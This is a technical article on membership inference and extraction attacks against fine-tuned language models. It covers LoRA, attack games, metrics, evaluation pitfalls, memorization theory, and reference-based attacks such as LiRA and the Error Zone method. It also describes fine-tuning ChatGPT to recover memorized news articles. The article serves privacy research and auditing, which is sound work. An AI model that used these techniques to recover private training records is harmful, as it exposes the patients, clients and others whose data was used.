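# Extraction and membership inference attacks against fine-tuned language models

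## Fine-tuning, the two attacks and how success is measured

Membership inference and extraction are attacks on the privacy of a language model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's discharge letter, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to output training text that the attacker did not have. Both attacks are a particular concern when a company, hospital or law firm trains a general-purpose model further on its own files, which is called fine-tuning. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) points out that the data behind general-purpose models comes mostly from large public collections, while fine-tuning sets are small, targeted and potentially very private.

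### Training and fine-tuning

A language model takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens, each given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole text. These products are tiny, so researchers take logarithms. The loss on a text *x* of *n* tokens is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

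$$L(x) = -\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n}, \qquad \text{perplexity}(x) = e^{L(x)}$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the token $x_t$ after the tokens before it, also written $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as a uniform guess among four tokens.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, step by step to lower the loss on the training text. As Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) observe in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, memorizing which token follows every passage in the training set would minimize this loss. In practice, models mostly learn general patterns, so a low loss on a text may mean that the model trained on it or that the text is boilerplate any competent model predicts well. Memorization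 is only the part of the model's fit to a record that comes from training on that record.

Developers first pretrain a model on a large general corpus. OpenAI pretrained GPT-2, a 2019 model that many privacy experiments use, on 40 gigabytes of web pages. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, called the base model, and continues training on a new and much smaller dataset, often for several epochs (full passes over the data). Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on 7,180 emails from the energy company Enron. The fine-tuned model is called the target model because it is the one under attack.

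Developers can choose how much of the network to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, 124.4 million of them in the smallest GPT-2. Head-only tuning updates just the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities and has 38.6 million weights in the same model.

Adapters leave the base model fixed and train a small set of added weights. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the bottleneck adapter, a small module inside each layer. It reduces the layer's *d* output values to *m* values, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to *d* values and adds it to the original output. Its weights start near zero, so at first the network behaves almost exactly as before. One module has 2*md* + *d* + *m* parameters. With *d* = 768 and *m* = 48, putting one module in each of GPT-2's 12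 layers adds about 895,000 trainable parameters, under 1% of the model.

The most widely used adapter today is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It adds a correction to a weight matrix of the base model, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a constant that scales the correction. The rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. Training changes only *A* and *B*, and *B* starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the base model. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a model of 7 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning updates all of them. At rank 16, LoRA trains 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many.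 Afterwards the developer can add the correction to $W_0$, and the merged model has the same shape and speed as one produced by full fine-tuning.

### The attacks as games

Researchers define both attacks as games between a trainer and an attacker, because a game fixes what the attacker knows and what counts as winning. For membership inference the standard version is the one in Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Applied to fine-tuning, it runs as follows:

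1. The trainer draws a set of records from some distribution, such as one hospital's notes, and fine-tunes the base model on it.
2. The trainer tosses a coin. On heads, the trainer picks a record at random from the training set, a member. On tails, the trainer draws a fresh record from the same distribution, a non-member.
3. The attacker receives the record, queries the target model and guesses how the coin fell.

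Real attacks compute a score for the record and classify it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record, treating lower loss as stronger evidence of membership. But boilerplate can have low loss even if the model never trained on the record, so stronger attacks compare the target model with a reference model that did not train on it, often the base model itself.

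The membership inference game counts only exact training records as members, which is narrower than what most people mean by a leak. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) replaced a few random tokens in training texts, in some trials only one. The attacks then flagged the altered texts as members less often than they flagged actual non-members, even though the altered texts kept nearly all of the original information.

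Extraction needs a different game, since the attacker starts without the record. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, defined one for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and phone numbers. The trainer fine-tunes a model on private records. The attacker can get the model's next-token probabilities after any text, and knows how many distinct pieces of PII the dataset contains, but not what they are. The attacker then submits a list no longer than that number, and the score is the share of the dataset's PII on the list. Success is measured by how far this score exceeds the best that anyone could reach without the model. In a variant called reconstruction, the attacker also gets a training sentence with the PII blanked out and has to fill the gap. In a third game, which Lukas and colleagues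 call inference, the attacker also gets a list of candidates that includes the right answer. Results from the three games are not interchangeable, since having the sentence and a shortlist makes the attacker's task much easier.

For longer passages, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), separates two standards. Text is extractable if someone without the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. It is discoverable if the model continues it correctly when prompted with the true beginning of the record. Discoverable memorization is easier to measure, and researchers usually treat it as an upper limit on what an outsider could extract. The match also has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives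 the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words. A phone number is far shorter than that, so studies of PII need another safeguard. Lukas and colleagues discarded every item that the base model produced or guessed before fine-tuning.

The two attacks often work together. An attacker can sample a large amount of text from the model, then run a membership test on the samples to pick out the likely training data. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes this way of reducing extraction to membership inference. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 in 2020. They selected 1,800 candidates, and more than 600 were verbatim training text.

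### Leakage of older data

Fine-tuning can also expose data from *earlier* training, which is a different problem. Chat models are trained to be less likely to reproduce their pretraining text, and further fine-tuning can undo this. Cooper describes how Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then obtained pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from OpenAI's training data, and Rando used the fine-tuning set only to extract them.

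*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a disputed 2026 paper, reports that three large models fine-tuned on one novelist's books could then reproduce up to 85–90% of other books. Cooper accepts the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine extraction but rejects the 85–90% figure, because it counts matches of only five words and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. The dispute doesn't bear on whether an outsider can recover the notes a hospital used for fine-tuning, because there the attacker wants the fine-tuning set itself.

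### What the attacker can see

An attacker with the least access can only type prompts and read answers, like any user of a chat product. Most membership attacks also need token log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a text, because the loss is calculated from them. Some commercial interfaces return them. If a developer publishes a model's full weights, anyone can download them and compute log-probabilities, inspect the network's internal state, calculate how training on a given record would change the network, or train it further.

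Knowledge of the base model also helps an attacker, separately from access to the target model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) assumes log-probabilities from the target model and access to its base model or a comparable public one. This is realistic for the many fine-tuned models built on open weights. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker can also fine-tune the base model to produce a custom reference model, for example through a commercial fine-tuning service. A result obtained with weights or log-probabilities is weak evidence about a product that returns only text.

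### Measuring success

The most common measure of a membership attack's success is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of members correctly detected against the share of non-members wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

An average like this can hide what matters for privacy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier and found it right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The attack recognized non-members well but couldn't reliably identify members. Conversely, an attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty, and does no better than chance on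 everyone else, has an AUC barely above 0.5 but is still a serious breach for the people it identifies.

They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members detected, at a low, fixed false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members. "TPR at 1% FPR" is the share of members an attack detects when its threshold is set so that it flags 1% of non-members. Papers fix the FPR at different levels, so their figures are not directly comparable. Mireshghallah and colleagues used 10%, while *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of membership attacks on the OLMo 2 models, uses 5%.

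Even a 1% FPR can be too high when few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 50% at 1% FPR, and the attacker has 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 are members. The attack correctly flags about 500 members, but it also flags about 990 of the 99,000 non-members, so only about a third of the flagged records are members. On a balanced pool of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, which most papers use, the same attack flags about 500 members and 10 non-members, a precision of 98%. The precision is higher only because members make up a larger share of the pool. If the attack could keep its 50% TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag only about 99 non-members in the large pool, and its precision there would rise to 83%. This is why auditors care so much about TPR at very low FPRs.

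### Why pretraining data is harder to detect

Much of the published scepticism about membership inference concerns pretraining data. Duan and colleagues tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The AUC stayed below 0.6 in every domain except computer code from GitHub. They attributed the low scores partly to training that passes about once over an enormous dataset, so any single record has little effect on the model. They also pointed out that non-members share a lot of wording with members. In biomedical papers, 41% of the seven-word sequences in an average non-member also occurred somewhere in the training data.

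These attacks used little compute, though, and a stronger one might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) largely settled that question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They pretrained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA, in which the attacker trains many reference models with and without a record and checks which group the target model's loss on that record resembles. The AUC never reached 0.7 against models trained for one epoch on a dataset of the usual size.

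The attacks worked better when models saw the same data repeatedly. Halving one model's dataset and going through it twice, with the total amount of training unchanged, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, with thousands of records where these models had millions, so weak attack results on pretraining data don't show that a fine-tuned model is safe.

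Hayes and colleagues also found that an attack can identify a record as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. The researchers then calculated how many attempts it would take to have a 90% chance of making the model complete each of these from its first 50 tokens. The easiest would have taken about 230,000.

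### How a careless comparison fakes success

Some earlier papers had reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 or higher on pretraining data, but many of them used texts from before the model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. Duan and colleagues tested the effect of this time gap. They kept the same models and attacks but replaced the ordinary Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 on, more than three years after the training articles. The AUC of the reference-based attack against the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. New articles mention new events and names, which alone makes them harder for the model to predict, so the attack was largely distinguishing old text from new.

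Differences in topic or wording have the same effect. When Duan and colleagues kept only the biomedical non-members that shared little wording with the training data, the AUC of the plain loss attack rose from 0.506 to 0.780. In fine-tuning, the equivalent mistake would be to take members from a cardiology ward and non-members from a maternity ward. A classifier given only the texts, and not the model, could tell those apart, so running one is a good check on any membership result.

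The problem persisted after the early papers. *CheckMIABench* (2026) identifies subtler mismatches of this kind in previous evaluations. After removing these mismatches, it reports negative results for existing attacks on pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* matches members and non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary, and adds a deliberately mismatched version so that researchers can see how mismatches affect an attack's score.

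Non-members that resemble the training data are easier to get in fine-tuning experiments, because the experimenter usually does the training. The experimenter only has to clean and deduplicate one pool of records, split it at random, and train on one half. An outside auditor of a finished model has no such split and must find non-members that resemble the private data, often without knowing what that data looks like.

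## What theory predicts about small, repeated training sets

When Hayes and colleagues shrank a pretraining dataset and repeated it, membership inference attacks on the resulting models improved. The mechanics of training explain part of this and suggest which records in a fine-tuning set are most at risk.

### How training on a record changes the model

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities:

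$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the correct next token is *y*, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_v$ is −1 if *v* is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is just $p_v$. Adding them gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

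The gradient is therefore the predicted distribution minus a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

Suppose a model gives the word "discharged" in a discharge letter a probability of 0.95 and a surname in the same letter a probability of 0.001. The push on "discharged" is 0.05 and the push on the surname is 0.999, about twenty times as large. Names, dates and account numbers are hard to predict, so the private parts of a record tend to get the strongest push.

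Ilić and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 after full fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. They counted how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Where the fine-tuned model's top prediction was wrong, the correct token had moved up at 69% of positions in members and 52% in non-members. Where the top prediction was right, the figures were 32% and 28%. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the two cases, because a token that the base model already ranked first can't move any higher.

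Training changes weights and not logits directly, and all records share the same weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient of record *i*'s loss with respect to the weights, a small training step of size η on record *j* changes record *i*'s loss by about

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

A step on the record itself gives a loss change of $-\eta\lVert g_i\rVert^2$, which is always a decrease. A step on another record lowers the first record's loss only if the two gradients point in similar directions, as they might for two letters from the same template. Membership inference depends on distinguishing these two effects.

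Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) found in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* that some records that fine-tuned models reproduce verbatim had a low loss from the start. Other memorized sequences started with a high loss, which fell quickly in some cases and slowly in others. They took one gradient step on each sequence, recorded how far its loss fell, and undid the step. They combined this with other measurements from the base model, such as perplexity, to predict which sequences the model would reproduce after one epoch of fine-tuning on a million sequences. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the predictions had an AUC between 0.900 and 0.999 on six kinds of text. It makes sense that the starting loss matters, because to reproduce 50 tokens the model must rank the correct token first at every position. A record that is already nearly predictable may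 need only a few small changes, while a string of surprising tokens can become much more likely and still not be reproduced. So the records that are easiest to identify as members aren't necessarily the easiest to extract.

### The arithmetic of repetition

In their GPT-2 experiments, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens for three epochs, so each sequence made up one part in 10,000 of the run. In a single pass over 15 trillion pretraining tokens, a sequence of the same length makes up about one part in 117 billion. Its share of the fine-tuning run is about 12 million times larger.

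Extra epochs don't change this share, because they repeat every record equally. They do increase how many times the model is trained on the record's tokens.

A record with a share 12 million times larger doesn't necessarily have 12 million times the effect. The push shrinks as the model learns. Once a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, the next push is a ninth of what it was. Other records can also teach the model the same text. If thousands of letters contain the same sentence, removing one letter hardly changes how well the model predicts that sentence. The effect also depends on the learning rate and on later training, which can overwrite what the model learned from a record. Trillions of tokens may follow a record in pretraining, while a fine-tuning run ends soon after its last pass over the data.

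Evidence from pretrained models also suggests that each additional copy of a text adds less memorization than the one before. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that verbatim memorization grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Ilić and colleagues write the change in a token's log-probability after fine-tuning as the sum of a memorization effect, from training on the record itself, and a generalization effect, from training on everything else. They assume the memorization effect is never negative. At positions where the model's top guess was wrong, the average change was about 0.3 for members and at most 0.04 for non-members. That difference multiplies the correct token's probability by roughly 1.3. But the members their attack missed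 in one experiment had an average change of −0.15, so the fine-tuned model predicted them worse than the base model did. Under their assumption, a negative generalization effect outweighed the memorization effect for those records.

### How much a model or adapter can hold

A different approach measures how much information a model can store about its training data. A model that gives a text the probability *p* can be used to compress it to $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model can compress ordinary text by learning general patterns as well as by storing the text itself, but random tokens have no patterns to learn, so any saving must come from storage. For example, a sequence of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 704 bits, so a model that encodes it in 300 bits has stored 404 bits of information about it.

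Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), trained GPT-style models from scratch on random data and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on increasingly large sets of real text, the models memorized until they reached this capacity, then memorized less about individual records as they began to generalize. Morris and colleagues also derived scaling laws in which membership inference gets harder as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity.

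The 10,000-sequence dataset contains 1.28 million tokens. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab study of when adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning, notes that the total loss during the first epoch is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize a dataset, and estimates this loss at about 1 bit per token for typical datasets. An old model such as GPT-2 predicts text less well, so a more cautious estimate is 5 bits per token (a perplexity of 32). By these estimates, memorizing the dataset takes between 1.3 and 6.4 million bits.

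A rank-16 LoRA adapter on two 4096 by 4096 attention matrices in each of 32 layers has 131,072 weights per matrix, or about 8.4 million in total.

| What training updates | Assumed bits per weight | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All of GPT-2 (124.4 million weights) | 3.6 | 448 million bits |
| LoRA adapter (8.4 million weights) | 3.6 | 30 million bits |
| The same adapter | 2.0 | 17 million bits |
| The same adapter | 0.53 | 4.4 million bits |

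The lower figures come from Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, who measured adapters directly instead of extrapolating from models trained from scratch. On a small frozen model, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, against 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same model. Placement made a large difference. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, adapters on the MLP layers, which process each position separately, stored 2.27 bits per weight. Adapters of about the same size on the attention layers, which carry information between positions, stored 0.53. The attention figure may be too low, because those adapters were sensitive to the learning rate and the runs were short. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits per parameter using factual statements instead of random tokens.

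At 2 bits or more per weight, both GPT-2 and the adapter can store the whole dataset. The adapter is too small only in the most pessimistic case, where it is attention-only and stores 0.53 bits per weight, and the text contains 5 bits per token. Capacity alone may therefore not explain why LoRA-tuned models usually leak less.

Storage capacity doesn't explain the effect of model size either. Borkar and colleagues found that verbatim memorization kept increasing as models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, by roughly 30% to 80% for each doubling, depending on the dataset. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even their smallest model had room for the entire training set.

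Real fine-tuning may use very little of the available capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per weight, it could have stored more than 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. They also planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in another training set and trained for three epochs. On average, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the dataset, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

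If a model has stored 4.5 bits about an identifier, someone trying to extract it would still face millions of possibilities. But those bits make the true identifier about 22 times as probable as it would be under random guessing, which is useful evidence for someone testing whether it was in the training data.

Learning speed is a more promising explanation for the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. When the lab tuned the rate for each method and put adapters on all layers, the two had nearly the same loss curves until the adapter ran out of capacity. Ilić and colleagues used the same rate for both, so their adapters may have learned less. A fair test would tune each method separately, stop both at the same loss on held-out text, and compare the leakage.

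### Rare records

Memorization can also make a model more accurate. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data, a learning algorithm can't reach the best possible accuracy without memorizing. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each input. Feldman defines the memorization of a training example as how much including it in the training set raises the probability that the classifier labels it correctly. For example, if including a medical scan raises the probability of diagnosing it correctly from 0.2 to 0.9, the scan's memorization is 0.7.

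The argument assumes that data comes from many subgroups, some common and most rare. In a dataset of *n* examples, some subgroups will be represented by a single example. A few of these "singletons" come from subgroups that make up about 1/*n* of all cases, so similar cases are likely to come up again, and memorizing the label will help with them. Others are outliers that may never recur. The algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds from one example of each. If it doesn't memorize any of them, it loses accuracy on the rare but real subgroups, so it has to memorize the outliers as well.

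Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to fit singletons:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons not fitted})$$

The constant $\tau_1$ depends on how common the rare subgroups are. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. The same reasoning implies that any method of limiting memorization, including differential privacy, reduces accuracy, mostly on rare subgroups.

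There are good reasons to doubt that this makes leakage unavoidable in a fine-tuned language model. Memorizing that a rare set of symptoms goes with a certain diagnosis is different from memorizing the patient's name. The theorem applies when the algorithm cannot tell useful rare examples from useless ones, but a developer can often recognize a phone number by its format and remove it before training. Starting from a pretrained model also helps, since the base model may already have learned about the rare subgroup. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito et al., 2024) cites later work by Feldman and Zhang in which fine-tuning required much less memorization than training from scratch. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describes further proofs that singletons need memorizing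 but says it is unclear whether they apply to more typical datasets.

### How leakage should fall as the dataset grows

Tobaben and colleagues derived a rate at which membership inference gets harder with more data. Their simplified model of fine-tuning represents each class by the average of its *S* training examples and scores a new example by how well it matches that average. Including a particular example moves the average by 1/*S* of the example's distance from the true class mean. The random choice of the other examples makes the average fluctuate by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the attacker's evidence:

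$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \approx \frac{c(x)}{\sqrt{S}}$$

at a fixed FPR. With four times as many examples per class, the attacker's advantage halves. The constant *c*(*x*) depends on the example and tends to be larger the further it lies from its class mean, so unusual records are more exposed at any dataset size.

They then fine-tuned the last layer of pretrained image classifiers and attacked them with LiRA. At the higher false-positive rates they tested, the average advantage fell at close to the predicted rate, with an exponent near −0.5. For the most vulnerable image in one medical dataset, the exponent was about −0.27, so halving the advantage takes about 13 times as much data. They extrapolated that, at an FPR of 10%, it would take 160 images per class to bring the average TPR down to the limit that differential privacy guarantees at ε = 1, and 7 million per class to do the same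 for the most vulnerable image.

The square-root law has no term for epochs and assumes that examples cluster around their class means, but text contains many rare words and unusual records. In one language-model experiment, Ilić and colleagues increased a LoRA training set from 10,000 to 250,000 sequences, and the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724, whereas the square-root law, assuming normally distributed scores, predicts a fall to about 0.59.

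### Where the predictions differ

For GPT-2, the capacity account and the square-root law make different predictions about adding records. At 5 bits per token, GPT-2 has room for about 700,000 sequences of 128 tokens. If capacity were the main constraint, increasing the dataset from 10,000 sequences to 100,000 should make little difference to an attacker, because every record would still fit. The square-root law predicts that the attacker's advantage would fall by about two thirds. Experimenters can test this by varying the dataset size while keeping the number of epochs and the learning rate fixed. They can test the gradient account by comparing surprising and predictable tokens within the same record, or by adding epochs without adding data.

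None of these theories covers the attacker's access to the model, or how someone without the record would find a prompt that makes the model produce it. Borkar and colleagues, for example, measured discoverable memorization by prompting the model with the true first 50 tokens of each sequence.

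## Membership tests that use the base model as a reference

Most fine-tuned models start from a public base model, so an attacker can often compare how well the model predicts a record before and after fine-tuning. The strongest membership tests on fine-tuned models rely on this comparison. Their main difficulty is that fine-tuning also improves predictions on records outside the fine-tuning data.

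### The loss threshold

The loss attack doesn't use the base model, so it tends to misclassify predictable texts as members. Suppose a hospital's model has a loss of 0.9 on a standard consent form outside the fine-tuning set and 2.8 on an unusual case history inside it. Any loss threshold high enough to classify the case history as a member will also classify the consent form as one.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested how well the loss threshold works when members and non-members are equally predictable. They paired documents from the same source with similar length and difficulty, then reran a late training stage of the open model OLMo 2 1B with one randomly chosen document from each pair added to the stage's 50 billion tokens. For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with each chosen document inserted once, the loss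 threshold had an AUC of 0.519.

Training on the inserted documents had a detectable effect on the model, but the loss test mostly missed it. The researchers also had the official run of the same stage, which used the same data without the inserted documents. Comparing each document's loss in the two runs raised the AUC to 0.767. One exposure among 50 billion tokens affects a model far less than fine-tuning does, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a fine-tuned model leaks. They are useful here because the official run showed the researchers what the model would have been like without the documents.

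The loss test works better on fine-tuned models, but it still identifies few records with confidence. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the test had an AUC of 0.725 and identified 4.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

### Domain gain and record gain

Comparing the target model with the base model removes much of the effect of difficulty. Let $p_T$ be the target model's probability and $p_B$ the base model's. For each token, the attacker computes the change in log-probability:

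$$\delta_t = \log p_T(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \log p_B(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

These differences add up to the log-likelihood ratio of the whole text:

$$\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_B(x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t = n\,\big[L_B(x)-L_T(x)\big]$$

Attackers usually divide by *n* so that long texts don't score higher just for being long. The result, here called the plain ratio, is the base model's loss minus the target model's loss. If the base model has a loss of 1.2 on the consent form and 3.5 on the case history, their plain ratios are 0.3 and 0.7, and the case history now ranks higher.

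However, the target model may predict a record better because it learned from similar records. To separate the two causes, imagine a third model, fine-tuned in the same way on the same dataset with only the record *x* left out. Call its probability $p_{-x}$. Adding and subtracting its log-probability splits the ratio in two:

$$\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_B(x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{-x}(x)}{p_B(x)}}_{\text{domain gain}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_{-x}(x)}}_{\text{record gain}}$$

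The domain gain comes from the hospital's other records and corresponds to the generalization effect that Ilić and colleagues describe. The record gain corresponds to their memorization effect. For a non-member, the third model differs from the target model only by randomness in training, so the record gain is about zero. But a non-member from the same hospital still has a domain gain. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on another patient's templated letter from 2.5 to 1.5, that letter has a plain ratio of 1.0 and ranks above the case history.

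Most of a fine-tuned model's improvement over the base model on members can be domain gain. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic texts modelled on Khan Academy lessons. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on held-out texts. Domain gain therefore accounts for 84% of the improvement on members, if the held-out texts give a fair estimate of it.

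Domain gain varies a lot between records, so the attacker can't fully correct for it by raising the threshold by a fixed amount. In the OLMo experiment, held-out documents gained 0.0243 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0286, while insertion added only 0.0221. The gain also depended on the source. Held-out scientific papers from the arXiv repository gained 0.0421, nearly twice what insertion added for papers, while held-out posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange gained 0.0066.

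Because of this variation, the choice of threshold matters. With one threshold for all sources, Banaei and colleagues found 3.8% of members at 1% FPR, because the papers' large domain gains raised the threshold. With a separate threshold for each source, they found 16.5% of members overall, with 52.0% of the StackExchange posts identified but only 5.5% of the full-length papers. Similarly, if an attacker set a threshold using ordinary web text and applied it to hospital letters, even letters outside the fine-tuning set would look like members.

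Domain gain also shows up in individual words. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. After fine-tuning on scientific papers, the model predicted "Background" much better, but the size of the improvement barely helped tell members from non-members.

### Estimating the missing model with LiRA

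An attacker rarely has a model trained on everything except one record, but can approximate it with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini, Chien and colleagues. The attacker fine-tunes its reference models, called shadow models, on random samples from the same kind of data. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the record's scores, such as its average log-probability, under the models that trained on it, and another to its scores under the rest. If *s* is the target model's score, the test computes

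$$\text{LiRA}(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density, and "in" and "out" mark models trained with and without the record.

Suppose a letter has an average log-probability of −2.60 under the base model and −1.85 under the target model, so the plain log-ratio is 0.75. Shadow models trained without the letter ("out") average −2.00 and those trained with it ("in") average −1.80, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. So 0.60 of the improvement is domain gain and only 0.15 is record gain. But the target model's score is three standard deviations above the "out" average and only one below the "in" average. The ratio of the "in" density to the "out" density is $e^{(9-1)/2} = e^4$, so this score is about 55 times as likely if the letter is a member.

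A non-member letter could have the same plain ratio of 0.75. If shadow models average −1.85 when trained without that letter and −1.65 when trained with it, its LiRA score is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. LiRA therefore easily separates the two letters, even though their plain ratios are identical.

Ilić and colleagues say this accuracy usually requires hundreds of shadow models. Each of their fine-tuning experiments finished within an hour on one high-end GPU, so training 200 shadow models could take up to about eight days. The "in" group must also be trained on every record under test, so each new candidate requires more training. An offline version avoids this extra training by using only models trained without the record.

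Data can be an even bigger obstacle than computing time. To train good shadow models, an attacker needs thousands of records that resemble the private ones. A hospital auditing its own model has such records, but an outsider usually doesn't. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes a less demanding approach by Bertran and colleagues, who train one small model to predict the distribution of the target model's scores and use no shadow models. They reported results competitive with LiRA at low false-positive rates.

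Banaei and colleagues point out that with a single reference model and the same assumed variance for every record, offline LiRA ranks records exactly as the plain ratio does. The plain ratio is therefore a very low-compute version of LiRA with the base model as its only shadow model. The base model is a poor shadow model because it was not trained on the private domain, so its score contains none of the domain gain.

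### The Error Zone attack

The Error Zone attack (EZ-MIA), which Ilić and colleagues introduced, keeps the base model as the only reference but changes which tokens count and how their differences combine:

1. Run the record through both models and compute the difference $\delta_t$ for every token.
2. Keep only the error positions, where the target model's most probable next token is not the one in the record.
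3. Add up the positive differences at these positions to get the upward sum *P*.
4. Add up the sizes of the negative differences to get the downward sum *N*.
5. Compute the score *P*/*N*, and flag the record as a member if it exceeds a threshold.

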